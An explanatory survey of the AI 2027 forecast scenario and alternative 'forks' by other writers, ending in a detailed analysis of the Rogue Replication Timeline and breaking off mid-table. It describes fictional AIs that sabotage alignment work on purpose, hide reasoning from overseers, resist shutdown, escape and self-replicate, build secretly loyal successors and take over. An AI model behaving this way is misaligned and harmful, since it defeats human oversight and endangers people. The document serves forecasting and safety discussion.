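# Forks of AI 2027: alternative versions of the scenario by other authors

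## What AI 2027 says and what counts as a fork of it

*AI 2027* is a story, told mostly month by month, about how superhuman AI might arrive. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The story starts in mid-2025 and splits in October 2027 into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which a small group of humans stays in charge.

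Other writers have since written scenarios that change something in this world. Each of these is a fork, and AI 2027 is its base scenario. Fork writers mostly assume that readers know the plot of AI 2027.

### From Agent-1 to the vote

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, which is fictional to avoid singling out a real company. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that are good at AI research, since a company that automates its own research can get further ahead of the others.

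AI 2027 tracks how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Algorithms supply only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from compute, the computing power for training and running AI, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate. So a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress about fivefold.

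| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that is bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost level with the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3's successor is close | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | about 50 |

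In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because experiments need compute and extra coding labor brings diminishing returns.

China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and short of chips. The Chinese leadership starts merging the country's AI research into a collective around DeepCent. It also wants OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and allow whoever has them to run it. Its spies expect to get only one chance to steal weights, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2's. The White House responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

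After the theft, China's DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain by August, with a multiplier of 10 against 25 and about 10% of the world's AI compute against 20%. That lead is small enough to frighten people, and from then on the fear of losing it influences nearly every American decision.

Meanwhile, the models are becoming misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. OpenBrain writes the intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec and trains each model on it, but it cannot check what the model has actually learned. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and it rewards honesty only where the graders can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest.

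The models in the scenario become misaligned gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 does whatever looks good to its overseers but isn't plotting against them, while Agent-4 is. Roughly, Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. Nobody can simply read its thoughts, because the models since Agent-3 have reasoned in streams of numbers instead of English.

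In the published story, OpenBrain's safety team concludes in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there if it escaped. No OpenBrain model tries this. Agent-4 has no reason to, since OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility where it is.

In September 2027, circumstantial evidence emerges that Agent-4 is sabotaging some of its alignment work. Agent-3, which tests it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as one would expect if Agent-4 were deliberately doing them badly. Probes, which look for signs of deception inside the model, also keep going off, but they sometimes give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the leadership hesitates because of competition from DeepCent. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times.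 Amid the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

That vote is the branch point, where the versions diverge. Everything before it is the trunk, which both endings share. The full text is a better source for planning a fork than the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, because they differ on when the AI is found to have lied about its results in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). In the *Summary*, the researchers know about the lie before the vote, whereas in the full text it comes out only afterwards, and only in one of the endings.

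### The two endings

The two endings of AI 2027 split over a committee vote on whether to keep Agent-4 running, and two members voting differently changes the result. The committee votes 6–4 to keep it running in the Race ending, which leads to human extinction, and 6–4 against in the Slowdown ending, in which humanity survives.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 and gives it one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee and then much of the government by being extremely useful, and AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. During 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side to build robot factories rapidly for an arms race. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace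 their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve everyone, but because both AIs are misaligned, it serves them instead. In mid-2030, once the robot economy no longer needs people, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

Lifland is less sure of that last step than the story suggests. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with Filan (2026), he puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources. He claims more firmly that the humans in this ending have lost the power to decide by the end of 2027.

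In the Slowdown ending, the committee first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It is a weak point in the plot that Agent-4 lets this happen, since it runs the company's cybersecurity. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. They go back to models that reason in readable English. The result, Safer-1, has a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned, but it cannot scheme without someone reading its plans. To protect its lead, the government gives OpenBrain the compute of the next five American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

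The researchers use Safer-1 as a test subject to develop a training method that instils the right goals, and by April 2028 they have an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. DeepCent did not have time for this work, and its AI is misaligned. In July the two AIs make a deal in which DeepCent's AI betrays its makers in return for a share of the resources in space. A treaty and a new Consensus-1 enforce the deal, much as in the Race ending, except that one of the two AIs is now on the humans' side. By 2030 a bloodless coup has toppled the Chinese government. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its control of the AIs.

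The authors do not recommend this path and call its technical assumptions optimistic. Lifland told Filan that they also tried to write a good ending for a world where a pause of two or three months is too short to solve alignment. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitics would not allow a longer pause.

### How the authors wrote it

They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and kept going until they reached an ending. Then they threw it all out and started again, several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They finished the Race ending first. Then they went back to the vote and wrote the Slowdown ending, this time choosing the outcome in advance and describing the most likely route to a world where humans remain in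 control.

The AI Futures Project's *Research* page carries five forecasts that back up the story's main assumptions:

- The compute forecast supports the claim that by 2027 companies train AIs with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants.
- The timelines forecast supports a superhuman coder in 2027. It extends a trend that the evaluation group METR measured, in the length of the software tasks AIs can complete, counted in the time a skilled human needs for them.
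- The takeoff forecast covers the stretch from that coder to superintelligence, which takes about a year. For each step the authors estimate how long humans alone would need, and then shorten it by the speed-up that AI gives.
- The AI goals forecast lists the goals such AIs could end up with, and argues that misaligned ones are plausible.
- The security forecast argues that OpenBrain could not keep its weights from Chinese intelligence.

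The supporting forecasts did not all shape the plot to the same degree. Lifland told Filan that the team did most of the compute forecast early and used it directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they wrote out a range of hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late and mostly explain dates that were already in the draft. The team kept those dates because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting too much of it. A fork that changes the dates is therefore correcting something the team was not committed to.

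The title is misleading about the authors' timelines. When the story came out, 2027 was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AI to reach general human level. Their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance, were later because forecasts like these have a long tail of slow outcomes. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031, and both have since revised them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

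The authors expect most details beyond the dates and main turns to be wrong. Lifland guesses that they gave Agent-4's specific goals something like a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also points out a problem with always picking the most likely next event. If each month has a 3% chance of something wild, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%, yet a writer who chooses the most probable outcome every month will write a story with none. He thinks AI 2027 probably has too few wild events.

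Confidence also drops as the scenario proceeds, even before it branches. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project explains that its tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, governments start to consider extreme moves.

### What counts as a fork

The authors invited readers to write a scenario that branches off "from wherever you think we first start to go wrong", and offered a prize for good alternatives. David Abecassis, who had given them ideas early on, wrote an alternate branch. Lifland was a little disappointed by the response as a whole. He told Filan that there were thoughtful pieces, but few good ones that built on the scenario, given how many people had read it.

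Plenty of writing responds to AI 2027 without being a fork of it. Three tests sort it out:

1. The piece keeps the fictional world: OpenBrain and DeepCent or their plain equivalents, and the conditions the story gives them.
2. It names a branch point, or makes clear where one must lie.
3. It changes a limited number of assumptions, and the other differences follow from those.

The last test matters most. Readers can learn how much one change affects the ending, but they learn very little if the writer makes eight other changes at the same time, however good the story is.

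The clearest example of how a fork is built is AI 2027's own Slowdown ending, although it is not usually called a fork because it is part of the base scenario. It has the same companies, stolen weights and misaligned Agent-4 as the Race ending, but it changes the result of the October vote. Everything after the vote, from the locked memory to the coup in China, is supposed to follow from that change.

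*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* is harder to classify. It accepts most of AI 2027's technical assumptions, and its writer describes the divergence as "primarily political, not technical". But it diverges in mid-2025, the opening chapter of AI 2027, so the two share technology forecasts but hardly any events. "Political" is also a broad label. A single political shock whose effects the writer then works through would pass the test of limited changes, but a new political surprise every few months would not. The piece barely counts as a fork, and it does so because its writer says what stays fixed and readers can check whether the story keeps to that.

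Scenarios written from scratch are not forks of AI 2027. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, contains five, which vary in how fast AI advances and how few developers control the best systems. In The Plateau, a shortage of training data holds progress back, and Europe gains as American investment stalls. This scenario and AI 2027 share no opening storyline, so their different outcomes can't be traced to a single cause. The AI Futures Project's own next scenario, *AI 2040*, is not a fork either. In it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that delay, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in their scenario, so its timeline already differed from AI 2027's.

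An essay that disputes only the dates is not a fork either. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, agrees that AI research will at some point be automatable, but "not as quickly as they expect". That may well be right, and the scenario itself says the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. But a slower pace would also change the events. If 2027 took three times as long, the October vote would fall in the spring of 2029, after a presidential election and possibly with different people on the committee, and DeepCent would be about a year and a half further along with its own chips. An essay that worked through those changes month by month would be a fork.

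## Choosing which assumption to change

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project promised $100 to anyone who found an error in its work, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about a forecast so much that they would have written a substantially different story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It is sensible to offer more for a scenario than for an argument, since it is much easier to argue that an assumption is wrong than to write out what would have happened instead.

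The page names three scenarios that predate AI 2027 and would have met the bar: *AI and Leviathan*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of The Future*. So the prize evidently did not require a fork, but it did require an ending. Kokotajlo told Yitz, the forum user who wrote *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, that the piece missed the bar mainly because it stopped too soon. He added in the same reply that very few people had taken up the offer.

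The AI Futures Project has apparently never announced a winner. A few weeks after AI 2027 came out, it confirmed two bets with skeptics and welcomed Yitz's piece as the first fork, but did not mention a prize. None of the 17 post titles for 2025 in its *Sitemap* mentions one either.

Writing a whole scenario is a lot of work for a reader who has one good objection. One commenter in the forum discussion of AI 2027 suggested pretending to have written a 100-page scenario that branches off somewhere, then writing only its three-page summary. This is a good way to try out an assumption because three pages are enough to find out whether the change produces a scenario worth developing.

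### The known forks

Besides Yitz's piece, five forks are developed enough to compare. Among them is the *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) by Alvin Ånestrand, who had commented on drafts of AI 2027. In his version, AIs copy themselves across the internet. In *AI 202X* (2025), by the forum user StanislavKrym, the AIs develop moral views of their own. In *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, by Shanzson, the public becomes aware of the danger.

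The AI Futures Project published the other two on its own blog, and both came out of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) makes OpenBrain's AIs secretly loyal to its CEO. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) adds competing AIs.

| Fork | Date | Branch point | What changes | What stays | Where it leads |
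|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yitz, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Spring 2025 | Mid-2025 | A market crash, conflict over Taiwan and protests slow the growth of compute | Most technical assumptions | The takeoff slips into the next decade |
| Ånestrand | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Rogue AIs spread, and Agent-4 later escapes | The pace of AI progress and the theft of Agent-2 | Two blocs share the solar system under a treaty |
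| Krym, *AI 202X* | 2025 | September 2025 | The AIs form their own morals, and nobody catches them | The race with China and a deal between the two sides' AIs | A partly benevolent version of the Race ending |
| Shanzson | After July 2025 | Mid-2026 | A dangerous episode alarms the United States and other countries | The Race story, running in parallel until early 2028 | Heavy regulation, close to a ban |
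| Kastner | October 2025 | July 2027 | Alignment works, but the CEO makes the AIs secretly loyal to himself | Dates, takeoff speed and OpenBrain's lead | The CEO holds the real power behind the president |
| AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | January 2027 | OpenBrain has two close rivals, and Agent-4 resists shutdown | Dates, fast takeoff and the theft of Agent-2 | Agent-4 escapes and offers itself to governments |

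There is no known fork from China, although Chinese news sites covered AI 2027. European groups have borrowed its format to tell different stories. *Europe 2031*, whose writers call AI 2027 a major inspiration, came out in June 2026. It is an 18,000-word scenario built around its own fictional character, according to *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (Science Business, 2026).

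The think tank CFG picked two variables first and then wrote scenarios, each with two endings, to cover the combinations. A fork writer works in the opposite order, starting with an existing scenario.

Of the scenarios that aren't forks of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, comes closest to being one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it starts in a timeline similar to AI 2027's and gives the United States unusual foresight and determination. Other countries behave as they normally would, and try to thwart America when it suits them. *AI 2040* therefore changes a single assumption, as a good fork should, but it doesn't branch from AI 2027's own storyline.

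### Sorting the changes by the five forecasts

Krym proposed sorting the possible changes by asking how the story would go if each of AI 2027's five supporting forecasts were different.

- Compute and timelines go together in Krym's account. If American companies fail to build human-level AI before 2032, China has time to catch up in chips. If China had twice as much compute as the United States, its leaders would be the ones choosing between slowing down and racing. If the two countries were level, aligning the AI might become impossible unless they cooperated.
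- Takeoff could be slower if AI research ran into diminishing returns sooner.
- AI goals are the weakest of the forecasts to Krym, who calls them a sum of conjectures. In AI 2027, Agent-3 helps to expose Agent-4. If both had the same goals, catching Agent-4 would be much harder.
- Security is where Krym puts Ånestrand's fork.

The scheme fits Krym's own fork best, since *AI 202X* changes the AIs' goals and follows the consequences. Yitz's fork fits if one sorts changes by their effect, since its political and economic shocks alter the plot by cutting compute.

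Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* is only partly a change to the security forecast, which is about whether OpenBrain can keep its weights from Chinese intelligence. In this fork, the first large wave of rogue AIs starts when someone open-sources a capable model, which no security measure at OpenBrain would have prevented. OpenBrain's own weights leak only later.

Kastner's fork also fits only partly. The AIs end up with a different goal, to serve the CEO, but the plot follows mainly from the assumption that the CEO is power-hungry and has too much access.

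The other two forks fall outside the scheme. Shanzson changes how the public reacts, which none of the forecasts covers. The other fork changes the number of American rivals, which they don't cover either. Krym listed the arrival of another company separately, as something else that could modify the scenario. The other fork also has Agent-4 resist, which changes its behavior rather than its goals, since Agent-4 already wants to avoid shutdown in AI 2027.

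Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) identified more assumptions of this sort in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Harms mostly likes the scenario, and the AI Futures Project summarized the response as eight disagreements. At most two of them belong under the five forecasts. Harms thinks that things may take slightly longer and that China may not clearly fall behind, which depends partly on chips. Of the other six, one is about humanoid robots and the rest concern how people and companies behave. For instance, Harms expects several American companies to stay close together in the race and to sell models as strong as Agent-3 instead of keeping them for internal use.

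In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, identified an assumption that is harder to spot. He left the dates aside and objected that only the leading AI's powers grow quickly in the story, while nobody else gets much better at defending themselves. The supporting forecasts contain no argument for this, because AI 2027 never states it as an assumption.

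Krym's scheme therefore needs a sixth heading, for how people and institutions behave. The AI Futures Project studied that mostly through its tabletop exercises, which are a rough guide to what a fork could change. In some runs, governments fail to pay attention and leave the leading company in charge. In some, Taiwan is invaded, and a few end in a world war. Cyberattacks happen in every run, so a fork without them would need a good explanation.

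### Why the takeoff usually stays fast

Forks often change who controls the AIs, how many companies compete or how governments respond. None of the six slows the takeoff itself, though Yitz's fork postpones it.

One reason is that people who doubt the fast takeoff tend to write essays, such as Steve Newman's *AI 2027 Is A Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The takeoff forecast estimates that getting to superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but that AI would shorten this to about a year by speeding up the research roughly 250 times. Newman objects that this works only if nearly every part of the research speeds up that much, because under Amdahl's law one slow step would hold back the rest.

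The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt argues that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task will require humans, so the serious potential bottleneck is compute for experiments. He thinks AIs with much better judgment could plausibly get 100 times more out of the same compute, because gains from research skill don't appear to slow down within the human range. A fork in which AIs can't get that much more out of the same compute would be a strong test of AI 2027, but nobody seems to have written one.

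Anton Leicht's argument would also make a good fork. Leicht expects AI progress to slow as AI becomes more important, because startups turn into corporate service providers, customers use compute that would have gone into research, and the public pushes back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real, but answered that the takeoff would last only about a year, mostly out of public view, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long.

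AI 2027's assumption of a single leading company depends on a fast takeoff, as do several of its other assumptions. The project argued that in a fast takeoff even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in ability. A writer who stretches the takeoff to five years would also need to rethink OpenBrain's lead, secrecy and funding.

The AI Futures Project also wrote two of the six forks, and it still believes in a fast takeoff.

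The dates are much more uncertain than the forks suggest. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that events had been moving roughly 65% as fast as in AI 2027. It also gave new median forecasts for the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

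Both forks from the AI Futures Project nonetheless keep the original dates. In the fork with more competitors, the AI Futures Project explains that changing too much at once "would muddy the analysis", and that much of the story would go similarly in 2030 or 2035. This is convincing for Kastner's plot, most of which happens inside one company, but less so for any story that depends on America's lead over China, since China may have far more chips of its own by 2032. Buterin also thinks his objections get stronger with longer timelines.

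In a funding request, *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, Vollmer (2025) put the chance that new endings would become a priority at 25–50%, and was especially keen on one with longer timelines. According to Krym's notes on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said he had begun an "AI-2032 branch". Vollmer gave higher odds, 50–75%, to an ending in which the American government responds wisely, which is the premise of *AI 2040*.

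### What makes an assumption worth changing

An assumption is a good one to change if it is in real doubt and if changing it would affect the ending but leave the writer enough of AI 2027 to work with. Few assumptions do well on all three criteria.

Tariffs are an example of a change that barely affects the ending. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge AI data center by 15–17% or more. The AI Futures Project accepted the figure but pointed out that the computation used for the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% is about six weeks' growth. A tariff fork would be AI 2027 with slightly later dates, unless the tariffs caused a full recession.

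Making the AIs less persuasive might not change much either. The project suspects that AI will be good at manipulating people, but its overall forecast doesn't depend on that. Humanoid robots matter even less. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors conceded having overemphasized them. The Race ending would work just as well with robots of another shape.

A fork that ends the same way as the original can still be worth writing if many readers expected the changed assumption to matter. For example, someone who believes humanity would survive the Race ending if the AIs were less persuasive could learn a lot by trying to write that version.

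Replying to Yitz, the AI Futures Project supposed that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, the chance that exactly one happens is 44%, and the chance that all three do is under 3%. A scenario with none of these shocks is still the most likely single scenario, because the 44% is split between three different shocks. This is why AI 2027 left them all out, and why a fork with one shock is a better choice than Yitz's, which has all three.

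A less likely assumption can be a good choice if the stakes are high enough. Kastner reports that the team's guesses for the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, if the AIs themselves don't take over. That is fairly unlikely, but neither of AI 2027's endings covers this outcome, and a company or a government could take precautions against it.

*AI 2040* is different because it assumes that America makes only good decisions, which nobody claims will happen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario is meant to convey policy recommendations. He calls the method "scenario scrutiny". The idea is that plans often prove unworkable when someone works out in detail how they would be carried out. In a fork like that, the changed assumption can be a wish as long as everything else is realistic, especially the behavior of people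 who want the plan to fail.

A fork can borrow detail from the base scenario only until its changes disrupt too many of the original events. Ånestrand describes reaching this point in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, written while planning the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. Early rogue AIs are too weak to disturb much, so most events could stay as they are in AI 2027. Agent-4 is too capable for that once it escapes, so Ånestrand was "forced to do more work". To fill the gap, the post compares four other scenarios with escaped AIs. They disagree on basic matters, such as whether anyone notices the escape, and Ånestrand called the result "a confusing mix".

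Adding rivals has a similar drawback. AI 2027 says little about the American companies trailing OpenBrain, so the fork with a closer race needed two invented companies, with their own models, safety policies and merger. Kastner needed to invent much less because AI 2027 already has a committee that oversees OpenBrain, an Agent-4 that builds a successor loyal to something other than the Spec, and a government that hands rivals' compute to OpenBrain. Kastner reuses all three, with the CEO as the secret beneficiary.

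The speed of takeoff is uncertain, and a slower one would affect the ending, but the base scenario offers little help in writing one. A writer could use the takeoff forecast to recalculate the dates, but it doesn't cover what Congress, DeepCent or the public would do with the extra years.

Some easier forks are still unwritten. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog listed variations on Kastner's story in which the president takes over instead of the CEO, the company's leaders know about the loyalties, or a small group seizes power and then fights over it. The last looks the most promising because the Slowdown ending already leaves the Oversight Committee in control of aligned superintelligence.

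## The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fork that starts in mid-2026

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2026, about fifteen months before the committee votes on Agent-4. An early fork usually takes a lot of work to write, because anything after it might turn out differently. Alvin Ånestrand limited that work by choosing a change that has little effect at first. The rogue AIs of 2026 cause trouble without disrupting the main plot, and most of AI 2027's events still happen on schedule until October 2027, when Agent-4 escapes.

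Ånestrand calls an AI rogue if it copies itself and operates without human oversight, even if it is still following a person's instructions. An AI that someone deployed to earn money, and that still sends them the money, counts as rogue once nobody can steer or stop it. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which suggests an AI that has turned on its makers, and the difference matters when comparing the fork with what happened in 2026.

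The idea of "rogue replication" predates Ånestrand's fork. The evaluation group METR published a threat model of it in November 2024. As Longterm Wiki summarizes it, AI agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. METR's staff disagreed about whether the simplest such agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. The fork gives one possible answer, with dates and numbers.

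### From an open release to a million rogue AIs

In the story, the first AI that could survive on its own appears in early 2026. Little happens for about six months, until a developer open-sources a model capable enough to do so, and anyone can download its weights. Some people run it carelessly. Others deliberately release copies with a mission, instructions to replicate and some starting cryptocurrency.

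The six-month delay makes sense given Ånestrand's estimate, in a reply to a reader, that openly published models trail the best closed ones by a few months and that rogue AIs would trail with them.

Governments hurriedly set up teams to find the rogue AIs and shut them down. They cannot eliminate them all without closing most of the world's data centers, which would cost too much, so they start monitoring compute and target the most harmful ones. OpenBrain and other leading companies help. American AIs protect US allies, and Chinese AIs protect China's partners.

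By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue AIs are running, and Ånestrand sorts them by purpose:

- **Earning money (70%).** Most send their income to the people or companies that deployed them. Some work for nobody and spend everything on more copies of themselves.
- **Cyberwarfare (20%).** Governments deploy these and pay for them at first. They are useful because they are hard to trace to a country and take risks that human operators would avoid.
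- **Miscellaneous goals (7%).** Their instructions range from helping as many people as possible to spreading a particular message or doing whatever they like.
- **Destructive goals (3%).** Some have malicious or merely curious owners. Others lose their ethical restraints when someone tampers with them, or when they retrain themselves.

Each group's share depends on how it grows. The money-makers start with more resources, and their earnings pay for new copies. The destructive group stays small because governments and companies put most of their effort into fighting it, but it never disappears, since AIs from the other groups keep drifting into it. The best part of the fork's design is that Ånestrand gives a reason for each share, so a reader who disagrees with a reason can change it and see how the share changes.

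These AIs can fine-tune their weights or write better software around the model, but they can't improve themselves much because they lack the compute to train a successor. Some join online communities of humans and AIs that work on AI development, and people can hire the AIs through a dark web marketplace.

In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, as in AI 2027. In the fork, the American government responds partly by letting Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Some copies rent computers from commercial cloud companies, and one company infers that its customer is Agent-2. If the company reported this, the authorities would probably seize the evidence without compensation, so someone there takes the weights and sells access to them. Other people persuade copies of Agent-2 to hand over their own weights. Within a month, anyone with enough compute can run Agent-2, and it replaces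 most of the weaker rogue AIs.

Other American companies get hold of it too, which cuts OpenBrain's lead over them to two months. Because OpenBrain has little lead left to protect and wants to keep its customers, it releases Agent-2 in April 2027. By then there are about a million rogue AIs.

A population that grows from 100,000 to 1 million in five months doubles about every six and a half weeks, or grows roughly 58% a month.

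The earlier growth seems to have been faster. At 58% a month, 100,000 AIs in November would mean about 10,000 in June, which is a lot for the start of a wave. If there were only 100 in June, the population had to grow a thousandfold by November, doubling about every two weeks. Ånestrand describes exponential growth in the first few months and says that shutdowns slow it later, which seems to fit a rate closer to the faster one.

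Ånestrand thinks growth also has to slow down after April 2027, because Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million instances. Without a slowdown, there would be 3 million rogue AIs by the end of June and about 16 million by October.

Even a million is five times the number of Agent-3 copies that OpenBrain runs that spring in AI 2027, although a rogue AI on rented hardware could run much more slowly than those. The count depends heavily on how much compute cloud companies will rent to suspicious customers. In the story, governments are making these companies check their customers' identities at this time, but many rogue AIs get around the checks by hacking, or by paying or deceiving people to get their help.

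The April figures are also hard to reconcile with the division into four groups. In Ånestrand's scenario, several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people support a movement for AI rights. The miscellaneous and destructive groups together make up a tenth of the rogue population, or about 100,000 AIs if the shares haven't changed. So most of the AI supporters must be ones that are supposed to be earning money or attacking foreign computers. They evidently want something besides what they were sent out to do, and Ånestrand says little about how they came to want it.

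### Small differences first, large ones later

The AI Futures Project put a small chart beside each chapter of AI 2027 to show the state of the world at that date. Fork writers can adjust the chart's numbers, which makes it fairly easy to measure how far a fork departs from the original.

| Date | AI 2027 | *Rogue Replication Timeline* |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | No rogue AIs at large | The first wave of rogue AIs |
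| Late 2026 | The Department of Defense starts contracting OpenBrain | The same, but OpenBrain also helps it fight destructive rogue AIs |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the White House responds with cyberattacks | The same, but Agent-2 takes part in the attacks and then leaks |
| April 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval is −28%, and 5% of Americans see AI as the country's most pressing problem | Net approval is −32%, and the share is 8% |
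| October 2027 | A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | Agent-4 discovers the plan to shut it down and escapes |
| Ending | Extinction, or a committee in control of superintelligence | Two politically balanced "half-worlds" |

A million rogue AIs lower OpenBrain's net approval (the share of people who approve of the company minus the share who disapprove) by only four points, which seems too little. By April 2027 the economy is shaky, and some anti-AI protests draw more than 50,000 people, compared with 10,000 at the protest in AI 2027. A small drop would make sense in 2026, because OpenBrain was already very unpopular and the first wave of rogue AIs came from someone else's model. But by April, most rogue AIs are copies of OpenBrain's own Agent-2, which OpenBrain has just released to everyone.

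By this date, the fork differs from AI 2027 even more in the AI race than in public opinion. OpenBrain's American competitors have Agent-2 and are two months behind, about the same as China, instead of three to nine. Much of AI 2027's later plot needs OpenBrain to be clearly ahead, including the government's attention to one company and the decision to leave everything to one Oversight Committee. So the leak should have started to change the main story well before October. Ånestrand has a good reason to keep the events of 2026, because weak rogue AIs can't do much, but less reason to keep those of summer 2027.

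The leak helps explain the ending. Ånestrand wants a world in which neither superpower wins, and model weights that anyone can buy reduce the advantage of whoever trained them. A writer could also make the two sides more balanced by changing what happens to Taiwan's chip factories. The two blocs also have roots in 2026, when American and Chinese AIs each defended their own side's partners against rogue AIs.

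In the fork, constant crises sustain the political will to cooperate, and the threat from Agent-4 makes the United States and China work together earlier and more sincerely than in AI 2027. The world settles into two halves that expand into the solar system together, under a treaty that superintelligent AIs oversee. The treaty resembles the deal behind Consensus-1 but comes out of a shared emergency.

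The most debatable point is whether a common enemy would have this effect. The two governments are responsible for many of the rogue AIs. Cyberwarfare agents' share of them rises from 20% to 25% in early 2027, and if it was still 25% in April, their number had grown from 20,000 to about 250,000. Each government would have good reason to blame the other for the attacks it suffers. Agent-4 is a more plausible common enemy than the earlier rogue AIs, because neither government sent it out and both could lose everything to it.

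### Copying events, then writing new ones

Ånestrand's *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* (2025), written before the fork, lists variables such as AI capabilities, security, public opinion and geopolitics, and describes how each affects the others. In one sketch, a criminal uses a leaked American model for scams, the public is furious, and the government forces AI companies to improve their security, which makes it harder for rival countries to steal models. The fork follows the same chain, except that models keep leaking and security never improves enough to stop it.

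Up to October 2027, the Rogue Replication Timeline adapts the events of AI 2027. Ånestrand keeps each event, its date and usually its cause, then adds the effects of rogue AIs. The only change to the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain is one more job for the company. The theft of Agent-2 changes more: China steals it for the same reasons, but the American response has a side effect that depends on a market for rogue AIs, which AI 2027 doesn't have.

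This stops working when Agent-4 escapes. Ånestrand's post *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which prepared the second half, compares four older stories that handle an escape in very different ways.

| Story | Do people notice the escape? | What the escaped AI does | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | No | Works with the copy that is still inside the company, where its development continues | Defeats humanity in the year after it starts writing nearly all the company's code |
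| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Yes, at once | Uses scams and threats, then presents the American president with demands | Days from the escape to the demands |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | No | Takes over an enormous amount of compute and retrains itself | Eliminates humanity within a month |
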